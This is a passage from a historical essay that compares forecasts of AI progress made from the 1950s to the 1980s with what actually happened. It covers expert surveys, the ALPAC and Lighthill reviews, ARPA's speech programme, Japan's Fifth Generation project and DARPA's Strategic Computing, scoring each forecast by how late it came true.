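| Automated rapid transit | 1974 to 1979 | 1983, with the driverless metro in Lille | 1.5 |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979 to 1990 | 1986, with the hospital program DXplain | 1.1 |
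| Robots in widespread use for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979 to 1990 | Not by December 2026 | At least 3.0 |
| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | About 2025 | 2.3 |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990 to 2010 | 2020, when driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix | 1.6 |

The median delay ratio is about 1.5. This includes the robots, although they are unresolved. Their ratio is already above the median and can only rise, so the median will be the same whenever they arrive. The uncertain forecast dates have a larger effect. The median would be 2.0 if they were all at the early end of their brackets and 1.2 if they were all at the late end.

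Some of the outcomes are debatable. Air traffic computers still don't track every small aircraft, and no highway steers cars. The year for the IQ test is approximate, partly because many tests aren't reliable at scores as high as 150. The translation forecast is the hardest to assign an outcome year. From 1977 a Canadian program called Météo translated weather bulletins grammatically, but it could translate little else. Counting Météo would cut the translation ratio from 4.2 to 1.0 and the median ratio to 1.3. The science panel had a similar item that didn't mention grammar, with a median forecast between 1971 and 1975. That item came true early, as the US Air Force was using rough translations from a program called Systran by 1970.

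Each median is built from even-chance dates, so even a well-calibrated panel should have about half of its events arrive late. Here, seven of the ten events were late, two were on time, and the medical program could be either because it falls inside its bracket.

Gordon and Helmer also asked each panellist for the year by which they were 90 per cent confident that an event would have happened. That wait was typically 1.8 times as long as the wait for an even chance. If the experts had been well calibrated, only about one event in ten would have a delay ratio above 1.8. Four of the ten do: the automatic libraries, translation, the robots and the IQ test. All four stay above 1.8 wherever in the brackets their true medians lie. This suggests that the experts were overconfident about how late the events could come, although ten events is a small sample and 1.8 is an average across three panels.

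The experts also made errors on subjects other than AI, and not all of their errors were optimistic. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the forecasts included a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. The experts also greatly underestimated population growth. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own retrospective, notes that they expected 8 billion people by 2100, when there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. Bauman also lists automated translation among the predictions that came true, although it came later than predicted.

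### Michie's poll

In June 1972 the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie brought ten people to Lake Como to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell 2023) uses archival records to show that he gave them a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. He asked when machines would have "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", on a scale from five to fifty years. Michie then put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and published the results in 1973. Open Philanthropy calls this by far the earliest expert survey on human-level AI.

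Of those who answered, 27 per cent expected such machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) The median answer is therefore 20 to 50 years, but it can be read in two ways.

The median depends on how the 50-year option is read. If the people who chose it had expectations spread evenly between 1992 and 2022, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. If the option is taken to mean exactly 50 years, the median is 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, uses the second reading, but notes that there seem to have been only five options, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. The same ambiguity explains why AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that almost all participants expected to wait more than twenty years. That fits the percentages only if most of those who answered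 20 years or less chose the 20-year option rather than a shorter one.

On either reading, the poll was far less optimistic than the famous quotations. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, which means by 1992 to 1997, but only about a quarter of Michie's respondents expected human-level machines by 1992. Grace found that their median expected wait was longer than in almost all later surveys up to 2015, where it was typically thirty to forty years.

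Part of the difference is probably that sceptics had less reason to speak up, and Grace notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys. Public statements are also scarce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute collection that Grace used has only eleven other public statements from before 1980, while Michie's poll received 63 answers to this one question.

Timing may also have mattered, because by 1972 researchers had seen some fifteen years of slow progress. But in 1970 I. J. Good, a prominent forecaster, still gave a central date of 1994, a wait about half as long as Michie's typical respondent expected two years later. The threat of losing funding may also have made Michie himself more cautious, as Powell argues after showing that Michie knew before the Como meeting that Lighthill's review was about to move funding away from his work. Whether that threat affected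 the other British respondents is unknown.

The 27 per cent were wrong by the end of 1992, and those who chose the middle option were wrong by the end of 2022, when no machine had the general intelligence of an adult. The 42 per cent who expected a longer wait were right. If the systems of December 2026 qualify, the wait was 54 years, and the median answer has a delay ratio of 1.1 if it is read as 50 years or 1.3 if it is read as 42. If they don't qualify, both ratios are minimums. Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do has a ratio of at least 3.3.

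Most of Michie's respondents thought such machines would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. According to his summary, quoted by AI Impacts, about half called the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

### Products on a deadline

In the third project, four researchers at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute asked experts about products. They presented the work at the field's main international conference in *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), and described their results to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum (1974), the magazine of the American electrical engineers' society.

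They began with 21 possible products and presented them to a workshop of engineers, who had to imagine advising a company called International Artificial Intelligence Products. The workshop agreed that 13 of the products, including a machine that used an animal's brain and visual system, were feasible and likely to be available within 15 years. Separately, 41 AI experts took part in a three-round Delphi study. The magazine gives their dates for prototypes of nine products, but not for commercial sale, so a working demonstration is enough to fulfill a forecast.

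Six of the nine can be scored. The ratios below use 1973 as the starting year and treat "late 1970s" as 1978, "early 1980s" as 1982 and "mid-1980s" as 1985. The magazine's descriptions were ambitious, so the table gives one date for a system that did a narrow part of the job and another for one that roughly matched the description.

| Product | Prototype forecast | Narrow version | Roughly as described |
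|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot that sees and handles parts | About 1980 | About 1980 (1.0) | About 1980 (1.0) |
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | About 1980, for fingerprints (1.4) | The same (1.4) |
| Automatic diagnostician | About 1980 | 1979, for lung tests (0.9) | 2024, for general medicine (7.3) |
| Robot tutor | Early 1980s | 1984, for programming (1.2) | 2023 (5.6) |
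| Typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed, as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | 1997, with more errors (2.0) | 2016 (3.6) |
| Game player that can be taught new games | By 1980 | 2005, from rules in a formal language (4.6) | 2017 or later (at least 6.3) |

The median delay ratio is 1.3 for the narrow versions and 4.6 for the full ones. The fairer figure depends on what the experts had in mind, but the magazine's descriptions fit the full versions better. The tutor, for example, was supposed to respond to the student's speech and offer interaction "near the level provided by a human teacher". A 1984 program that corrected students' typed code falls well short of that.

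The experts' date for the diagnostician was a year too late on a narrow reading of the forecast and 44 years too early on a broad one. PUFF, an expert system that interpreted breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital, met the narrow reading. It took its data directly from the instruments, as the forecast required, but covered only the lungs. The 2024 date for the broad reading is based on a Google system that questioned actors playing patients with a wide range of complaints.

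Two of the other three products, a voice-operated order taker and an "automated intelligence system" for monitoring streams of data, had no clear threshold for success. The third was computer-controlled artificial organs, with prototypes forecast for the mid-1980s. These are hardly AI, but the forecast was fairly accurate for the heart. *Computer Chronicles Revisited 50*, a blog post about a television programme of November 1985, describes a mechanical heart from Penn State that had recently kept a man alive for ten days. There is still no permanently implantable artificial liver.

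The four researchers wrote in IEEE Spectrum that they were conscious of tendencies "to overestimate near-future possibilities and to underestimate longer term prospects". Their forecasts for the tutor, the typewriter and the game player were still wrong. The workshop had also expected all three to be available by about 1988.

### What a group's median leaves out

A median date reflects the typical view of the group surveyed only if the people who answered resemble those who didn't. RAND approached about 150 experts. Of the 82 who returned at least one questionnaire, 42 were RAND's own staff or consultants. On average, each panel returned only 14.5 questionnaires per round, and its membership kept changing. The automation forecasts therefore come from roughly fifteen people at a time, some of whom had volunteered from other panels. AI Impacts found almost no information about how Michie chose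 the participants in his poll.

Agreement within a group is also easy to mistake for confidence. If ten experts all give 1990 as the even-chance date for a machine, both quartiles are 1990 and the forecast looks precise, even though each expert may think the machine could easily take until 2050. RAND also asked for 90 per cent dates, whereas Michie's respondents apparently just picked an option.

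Agreement among experts also does not make a forecast right. Between the early and final rounds, the gap between the quartiles on RAND's repeated questions typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. It shrank least on the automation panel, to 73 per cent of its original size. Gordon and Helmer admitted that seeing the group's answers puts mild social pressure on its members, and that the method might have overridden outliers who were right. For the IQ test, the final quartiles ran from 1984 to 2000, and the real date was about 25 years after the end of that range.

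The reasons behind the dates are mostly missing. Gordon and Helmer regretted not pressing dissenters harder for their reasons, and not giving the other participants a proper chance to criticise those reasons. Firschein and colleagues learned more from interviewing participants after a round than from their questionnaires. They also found that some experts who disagreed with the Delphi approach answered half-heartedly because they did not think revising the questionnaire was worth the effort. Completing all three rounds took about five hours, and most experts had little time to spare. Participants tended to rate themselves as moderately expert, which made it hard to give the real specialists more weight.

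The later two studies also came from the same small community. Firschein and colleagues included Michie's results in their 1973 paper, and Grace found that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had then counted those results as a second survey in its collection. Michie made the 1973 paper the only preliminary reading for a course he proposed at Edinburgh.

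## Funders' targets and reviews, 1954 to 1976

Funders' expectations for AI research are also well documented in three cases: machine translation and speech recognition in the United States, and AI as a whole in Britain. Funding shrank or ended in all three, but the forecasts behind it turned out very differently.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer translating Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the team had chosen the sentences in advance. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said in IBM's press release that in five years, perhaps three, machine translation in important fields of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact".

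The machine translations from 1954 were in good English. *Language and Machines* (1966) includes samples such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." The report came from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the National Academy of Sciences set up in 1964 for the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, the three agencies funding the research. The committee compared the 1954 samples with four programs' recent translations of an article about space biology, and the old samples were easier to read. One of the newer programs translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Another printed "onion/bow" and left the choice to the reader, because the Russian word *luk* means both.

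This problem is easy to miss with a small vocabulary. A sentence containing five words with two possible translations each has 2⁵ = 32 possible renderings, most of them nonsense. A team working with 250 words can pick sentences that avoid such words, but a team translating a scientific journal can't. Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, called this a "semantic barrier", meaning that a machine would have to understand what it was translating. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made the same argument a few years earlier.

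ALPAC had test results as well as samples. People who read raw machine output in physics were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Human editing cut the loss of comprehension to 13 per cent in physics, but only from 25 to 23 per cent in the earth sciences.

Editing also raised the cost of the Air Force's machine translations to $36 per thousand Russian words, against $33 from human contractors. A government service that used freelance translators charged $16 per thousand English words. It had 4,000 translators under contract and needed about 300 of them in an average month, so there was no shortage for machines to relieve. The government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years, while its total translation bill was about $13 million a year. At that rate, the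 research would have had to cut the bill by 15 per cent to cover its own annual cost.

Paul Garvin, the linguist who had worked out the rules for the 1954 demonstration, by then worked at the electronics company Bunker-Ramo. He told the committee that he would not advise his employer to sell even edited machine translations.

ALPAC then made its own forecast about machine translation, which it defined as producing useful text without human translation or editing. It wrote that "none is in immediate prospect" for general scientific text. The committee thought quick success very unlikely but did not rule it out. Yngve told its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, that fully automatic translation would be feasible and economical some day, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon.

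ALPAC's forecast held up well, though it gets no formal score because "immediate prospect" isn't a date. Systran's rough translations of 1970 don't count against it, because ALPAC had already looked at similar output and found it mostly decipherable but slow and painful to read, and sometimes misleading. Grammatical translation of general text arrived in 2016, fifty years after the forecast.

Dostert did much worse. He wrote "may well," which is stronger than "may" but not a promise, so his forecast is a miss only if he thought success was more likely than not. The delay ratio is 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2 if Systran's rough Russian translations count as success, and 62 ÷ 5 = 12.4 if the translations have to be grammatical.

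ALPAC may have helped its own forecast come true, because cuts followed its report. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, named only the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few American institutions that still had translation projects. Pangeanic's *ALPAC report*, on the translation company's website, adds Wayne State University to the survivors and calls the report's impact exaggerated in some respects. But Hutchins (1996) points out that most funded research on language processing at the time was on translation, so the cuts also affected the wider field. Pierce had asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for basic work on language and computers, partly because colleagues feared that readers of the report would cut funding for that work too.

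AI Archaeology, a website that reassesses the report, estimates that American research stagnated for about twenty years as a result. But a self-fulfilling forecast probably explains only part of the fifty-year wait, since researchers in Canada and Europe carried on and did not succeed either. The neural networks that eventually worked needed far more computing power and digitized translations than anyone had in the 1970s.

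### ARPA's speech programme

In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell recommended that ARPA fund a five-year programme on connected speech, meaning ordinary sentences spoken without a pause after each word. Almost nobody had experience building such systems. The group set numerical targets, and Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* compares them with the results of Harpy, the system he and Bruce Lowerre built at Carnegie Mellon.

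| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many | Five |
| Task | One narrow task with an artificial grammar | Finding documents, with an artificial grammar |
| Errors in meaning | Under 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About a tenth of that |
| Date | 1976 | First shown in September 1976 |

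An error in meaning is one that produces the wrong response. If Harpy transcribed "the" as "a" but found the right document, the mistake did not count as an error in meaning.

Progress was too uneven for the result to look safe in advance. Carnegie Mellon's first system, Hearsay-I, got 69 per cent of sentences wrong over a range of tasks in 1972. Its second, James Baker's Dragon, reduced that to 51 per cent in 1974 but ran five to ten times more slowly. Dragon stored every permitted sentence, in every permitted pronunciation, as a path through one large network, and searched all the paths for the best match to the sound. Harpy kept the network but used *beam search*, which kept the number of possibilities from growing too large by following only the best path and those that matched nearly as well, and dropping the rest at each step.

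But the targets were easier than they sound. An artificial grammar allows only certain sentence patterns, so the test excluded requests phrased any other way. The team also tuned Harpy to each speaker's voice. A version without that tuning had a 7 per cent error rate with 20 speakers, but they were reading strings of digits instead of using the thousand-word vocabulary. Reddy wrote that Harpy's design would not extend easily to vocabularies of over 10,000 words.

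Harpy met every numerical target on time, for a delay ratio of 5 ÷ 5 = 1. It could be scored as a miss only if five speakers do not count as "many". Reddy called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. He was judging his own work, but against targets that had been public for five years.

DARPA, as the agency had become in 1972, ended the programme anyway and did not return to speech until 1984. The timing suggests that the reason was the military priorities of George Heilmeier, who became director in late 1974. By the spring of 1975 he was pressing for university AI research to move to problems of direct military use, and he was criticising the speech programme more than a year before anyone had seen Harpy work. In a 2007 interview in DARPA's records, Heilmeier recalled that the Pentagon's big worries in those years were surface-to-air missiles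 and Soviet submarines. Harpy, which found documents for five people in a computer room, had little to offer on either problem.

The agency may have wanted speech recognition for ordinary use and been disappointed that Harpy met the targets without providing it. If so, the mistake was in choosing the targets, and the forecast that researchers could meet them was still right.

### The Lighthill report

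By 1971 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research, and Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, the PDP-10. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view. Lighthill worked on the review for 39 days and charged £491.40. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered him at the start, which Bushell links to its worries about cost. Haigh went further in *Communications of the ACM*, writing that the council commissioned the review specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

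Lighthill (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, divided the field into three. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading print or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, the "bridge" between them, was "building robots", which for Lighthill included programs that played chess or solved puzzles. He thought A and C had respectable achievements, if fewer than people had hoped. B had failed, he wrote, and without it there was no single field of AI to support. (Michie had drawn almost the same map, bridge included, in his own report to the council on computing in 1964. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his from it, directly or indirectly.)

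Lighthill's main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid increase in the number of possibilities as a program's stock of knowledge grows. Programs succeeded only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject. He applied this argument even to the work he admired most, Terry Winograd's program for conversing in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. The program needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about that table, and Lighthill expected the explosion to make the method unworkable for any much wider subject. He was right about the method, which had the same weakness as the 1954 translation program.

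The report also contains forecasts by AI's supporters. In 1972, "able and respected scientists", whom Lighthill did not name, had written to him that the possibilities for the 1980s included an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge. They also wrote of the prospects if machine intelligence exceeded human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill contrasted these forecasts with what he saw as the general conclusion of people who had studied the work, that it was unrealistic to expect the twentieth century to produce highly general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge.

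His own forecast ran for 25 years, to 1997, and he refused to speculate beyond 2000. He expected substantial progress in the parts of A and C where researchers worked closely with engineers, psychologists or biologists. He also expected that general-purpose robots would continue to disappoint, that their funding would shrink, and that AI would split up as its parts joined neighbouring subjects.

The council published replies alongside the report. Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' papers without asking for their opinions, and had not asked to see Edinburgh's robot work when he visited. He also rejected the description of category B, arguing that robots were test equipment, like the wind tunnels used in designing aircraft. Aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft to the flight of birds. Michie argued that the centre of AI was likewise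 a theory of intelligence, still at a primitive stage.

The other replies were less help to Michie. The computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with Lighthill. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, defended basic AI research and thought the wilder forecasts were irrelevant to its merit, but he judged that much of the British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories.

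McCarthy, at Stanford, argued in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill had left out AI's main scientific aim, the study of information and problem-solving in their own right. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had rules of thumb to reduce it. He also disputed Lighthill's example of automatic aircraft landing, which conventional engineering had solved without AI. That worked, he argued, because the runway was clear and had radio signals, but landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI.

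McCarthy conceded that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions of what computers would do and by when, and that "regrettably they were mistaken" about their schemes. He wanted future inventors to express their hopes more guardedly. He also mentioned that he would lose £250 if chess programs had not improved enough by 1978. In 1968, he and Michie had bet David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy lost one game to the best program in 1978 but won the match, and he did not lose a match to a computer until 1989.

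| Forecast | Deadline | Result by December 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed scientists 1972: all-purpose intelligence possible in the 1980s | 1989 | Did not happen in time, but they called it only a possibility | At least 3.2 |
| Unnamed scientists 1972: machine intelligence exceeds human | 2000 | Miss | At least 1.9 |
| Lighthill 1972: no highly general learning system with a large body of knowledge | 2000 | Hit | None |
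| Lighthill 1972: general-purpose robots keep disappointing | 1997 | Hit | None |
| Lighthill 1972: progress in specialised automation | 1997 | Hit | None |
| Lighthill 1972: AI splits up into other subjects | 1997 | Hit or miss, depending on the reading | None |
| McCarthy and Michie 1968: a program beats Levy | 1978 | Miss | 2.1 |
| McCarthy 1974: master-level chess needs more than better search | None | Miss in 1983 | None |

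Lighthill claimed in a 1986 interview that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". He had a good case on specialised knowledge, since the expert systems of the time depended on it. His forecast that the field would split is more doubtful. Vision, speech and robotics did become separate specialisms with their own conferences, but they didn't become part of engineering and biology, and AI kept its name and its societies. He was most clearly right when he forecast that something difficult would not happen.

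Lighthill was less reliable on particular abilities. He wrote that recognising handwriting "appears completely out of reach", but by the mid-1990s American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He thought a machine could learn to recognise words from more and more speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. In 1988 a Carnegie Mellon system called Sphinx, trained on recordings of about a hundred people, did so with roughly a thousand words. He put no date on either claim, but both were among his reasons for thinking the field had disappointed, and both were proved wrong within his 25-year horizon.

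McCarthy made almost the reverse mistake about chess. He expected master-level play to require programs that recognised patterns and "chess ideas", as people do. Belle, a machine built at Bell Laboratories, reached master level in 1983 mainly by searching very fast. Neither McCarthy nor Lighthill foresaw that the general systems of the 2020s would come from training large neural networks. Lighthill had classed neural networks as part of the study of the brain.

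### Did failed forecasts cause the cuts?

The record doesn't fit well with the idea that failed forecasts were the main cause of the funding cuts. Dostert's five-year forecast expired in 1959, but the agencies kept funding machine translation until ALPAC reported in 1966. The speech programme lost its funding even though it met its targets.

Machine translation is still the strongest American case for the claim. The agencies had paid for a practical product, and after a decade machine translations were worse than human ones and no cheaper. But ALPAC found no pressing need for machine translation, and wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been one. If translators had been in short supply, the same poor results might have led to more spending.

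The best-known rival explanation is the Mansfield Amendment, the 1969 law tying military research to military needs. It can't explain the translation cuts, which came three years earlier, or the cuts in Britain. It also didn't stop ARPA from starting new AI work. According to KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, the agency's computing office still had budget categories for "intelligent systems" and "speech understanding systems" in the 1971 financial year. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, attributes the change to a 1973 law, which would fit the later cuts better.

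How directors applied the rule probably mattered more than its wording. Good Science Project describes Heilmeier's time at DARPA as the first prominent period in which the agency took a narrower view of what was useful to the armed services. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* adds that the computing office lost its freedom to choose its own basic research. The office's heads had customarily chosen their successors, but Heilmeier appointed an army colonel, David Russell. This explains what happened to the speech programme much better than failure does, because the pressure on the programme began before the results were in.

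In Britain the two explanations are hard to separate. Lighthill wrote of the "lamentable failure" of inflated predictions, and he used the letters of 1972 to argue that researchers were still making them. But before he began writing, the council was already worried about costs and had suggested a direction for his report. Personal conflict also played a part. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill told the council's successor that his report had helped Edinburgh's AI work to flourish "while Michie moved to the sidelines". The failed forecasts gave the council a respectable public argument for something it was already considering. It is impossible to tell whether the council would have gone ahead without them.

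AI also had very few sponsors, which made each of these decisions more damaging. Three agencies paid for most American work on translation, one paid for the speech programme, and Edinburgh relied heavily on a single council. Haigh attributes this to the cost of large computers, the concentration of research in a few laboratories and, perhaps most importantly, the lack of products that could attract other backers. If machine translation had arrived by 1959, as Dostert forecast, the field would have had paying customers, and a committee in Washington could not have done it so much harm.

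## Programme targets and market forecasts of the 1980s

Most AI forecasts of the 1980s were about machines for particular jobs, such as configuring computers, advising pilots or translating documents. The collection that Muehlhauser studied contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on trends in computer hardware rather than on expert systems.

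*Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983) collects papers in which leading researchers looked ten years ahead. Margaret Boden of Sussex University expected expert systems to multiply enormously, which they did. She also correctly expected that programs that taught themselves to follow new kinds of story would not have much success, and that organising very large stores of knowledge would remain an unsolved problem. Her forecast that manufacturing and clerical jobs would be "decimated" was less accurate, as American factories employed almost as many people in 1993 as in 1983.

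Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired the main committee of Japan's Fifth Generation project, wrote that computers' intelligence would improve "to match that of a human being". But he was explaining how computers would become easier to use, and he offered no test of intelligence. The targets in the government plans were much more specific, so they are better to score.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the ten-year Fifth Generation computer project in 1981 and started it in April 1982. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, explained the project as a response to a coming surplus of computer chips. In 1984 manufacturers were already making about 25 chips a year for every person on Earth, and he thought only consumer products could absorb many more. Consumers, in his view, would need computers that they could talk to and that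 could reason from stored knowledge.

The main measure of progress was how many logical inferences a machine could make per second. An inference is a single step, such as concluding from "all whales are mammals" and "Moby is a whale" that Moby is a mammal. The researchers began with a machine that made 30,000 inferences per second, which Gaines dates to December 1983, and ultimately wanted one that made a billion. Nobody expected one processor to become 33,000 times faster in a decade, so the plan depended on hundreds of processors working on the same problem at once.

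By 1992 the project's parallel machines had passed 100 million inferences a second. This met the low end of the range in the original plan but fell short of the billion-a-second target. Few customers wanted the machines. General-purpose workstations were improving quickly and ran the same kind of program for much less money.

The plan for translation was a 100,000-word Japanese and English dictionary and 90 per cent accuracy. This target is hard to score. If the 90 per cent refers to words, and errors fall at random, a ten-word sentence comes out entirely right only 0.9¹⁰ = 35 per cent of the time. Such a system might help a professional translator but would frustrate anyone else. If the goal was grammatical translation of general text, it was met in about 2016, a delay ratio of 34 ÷ 10 = 3.4.

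The aim for speech was to let ordinary people talk to the machine. The electronics company NEC already had a system that recognised continuous speech, but only from one person, who had to record every word beforehand. The Fifth Generation researchers concentrated on *logic programming*, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, and on hardware to run it. They did not deliver a general replacement for NEC's system. By 1992 the official *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* described the aim as combining knowledge processing with parallel processing, a much narrower goal than building a computer anyone can talk to.

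*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. The project's announcement prompted far more spending abroad. *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl, 1986) gave the budget of ESPRIT, the European Community's response, as $1.5 billion, though AI was only part of that programme. Gaines thought Western governments believed Japan's plan because the country had done so well in cars and semiconductors, but success in those industries was little guide to whether logic programming would work.

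### DARPA's Strategic Computing

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out a programme costing about $600 million in its first five years. Its three showpiece applications were a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted specific applications because he had to win support for the programme in Washington. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, thought research was too uncertain for that and preferred to develop general technology.

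Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe how DARPA chose the vehicle's milestones. Clinton Kelly, the manager in charge, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He found their answers too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly considered too easy and the researchers considered too hard.

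So the milestones were partly a management tool, and missing a deliberately ambitious target is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than missing a sincere estimate. But DARPA also wrote that it believed the goals were achievable, and it asked for money on that basis. It seems fair to score them as forecasts if we remember that at least some of the people doing the work would have given later dates.

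#### The vehicle

DARPA's example was a reconnaissance vehicle that could travel up to 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h, navigating by a digital map and landmarks. The starting point was a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved along a corridor. A person walks a metre in less than a second, so even walking pace required computers about a thousand times as fast.

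DARPA's plan put the computing needs of the real vehicle's vision system at 10 to 100 billion instructions a second in one passage and at a trillion in another. The most powerful conventional computers ran at 30 to 40 million, so the required improvement was anywhere between 250-fold and 33,000-fold. The computer also had to fit in the vehicle and use less than a kilowatt of power.

In its first public demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. It steered by sight for 870 metres and used stored data for the rest. DARPA claimed that no autonomous vehicle had ever driven so fast.

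Then the engineers at Martin Marietta, the main contractor, found that changes in the road's appearance made it hard for the vehicle to find the road. These included shadows, dirt tracked onto the tarmac, surface repairs and low autumn sun on polished pebbles. One road-finding program worked only on flat ground. Another handled hills but failed on curves, and one that could handle both ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Roland and Shiman report that the engineers increasingly worked on whatever the next demonstration required rather than on more general abilities.

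The contracts were also awarded in an unhelpful order. Martin Marietta was hired in August 1984, but some of the researchers meant to supply its vision software did not get contracts until a year later, and three groups had to wait until 1986. Researchers who had software struggled to get time on the vehicle because the engineers were always preparing for another demonstration.

In 1987 the vehicle crossed about 600 metres of rough country at 3 km/h. This was an achievement, but roughly a hundredth of the distance and a twentieth of the speed in DARPA's example. By then DARPA had given up its goal of achieving reconnaissance in a changing environment by the early 1990s, and it ended the vehicle project at the end of the year. The Army, the intended customer, had never seen an urgent need for a robot vehicle and had not committed money to its early development.

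The research did better than the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon had proposed a cheaper test vehicle in 1985, partly because its researchers could not get enough access to the large one. This became Navlab, a converted van, and Haigh calls the work an important foundation for later developments. In 1995 a successor steered itself for most of a trip across the United States, though people worked the pedals. DARPA returned to the problem with a desert race, which a Stanford car called Stanley won in 2005 by driving 212 km without a human driver. According to R&D World, Stanley's laser scanners reached only 30 to 40 metres ahead, and the car followed satellite waypoints. Satellite navigation had removed one of the hardest parts of the 1983 plan, working out the vehicle's position from landmarks.

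#### The pilot's assistant and the Navy's planner

The pilot's assistant was supposed to monitor the aircraft's systems, assess threats, suggest new plans and take spoken commands in a noisy cockpit. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated a version that dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. The project was still on schedule, because the developers expected faster computers to close the gap, and faster computers did arrive.

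According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the Pilot's Associate could not reliably recognise other aircraft's manoeuvres or predict where they would lead. Its separate expert systems also gave conflicting advice because each had its own objective, although Lockheed partly solved this problem. The project had stalled by about 1991, though the system's speed was not the cause, and it never put an assistant in a standard Air Force cockpit.

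The Navy's planning system worked. In 1985, DARPA's contractors installed computers at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and gave them the same data as the commanders. Naval officers tested each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. By 1987 the system could do in 90 minutes some planning tasks that had taken 15 hours. Its task was easier than that of the pilot's assistant, since it didn't have to cope with g-forces or answer within seconds, but the constant testing on real data probably helped too.

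#### Speech

DARPA set unusually clear targets for speech recognition. By fiscal year 1988, a system was to recognise sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary after adapting to the speaker, and by 1992 it was to handle 10,000 words from anyone, with natural grammar and moderate background noise. Carnegie Mellon had a 1,000-word system running in real time with over 90 per cent accuracy in 1987. According to teaching slides from SNU Biointelligence Lab (2012), Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx program recognised 10,000 words from any speaker. By 1992 DARPA's tests included vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words, but volunteers were reading newspaper text aloud in quiet rooms and the programs still made frequent mistakes.

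Speech and vision researchers both got much faster computers. Speech researchers already had statistical methods that improved with more computing and more recordings. Roland and Shiman concluded that vision researchers could process the incoming images but lacked algorithms that would interpret them with human speed and accuracy. DARPA had assumed that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved, which was roughly true for speech but not for vision.

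The table scores both governments' targets. Strategic Computing's ratios run from 1983, and the vehicle has the same deadline as DARPA's last vision milestone.

| Target | Deadline | What happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation: 100 million to a billion inferences a second | 1992 | Over 100 million by 1992; hit at the low end, miss at the high end | 1.0 at the low end |
| Fifth Generation: translation with 90 per cent accuracy | 1992 | Miss; grammatical general translation in 2016 | 3.4 |
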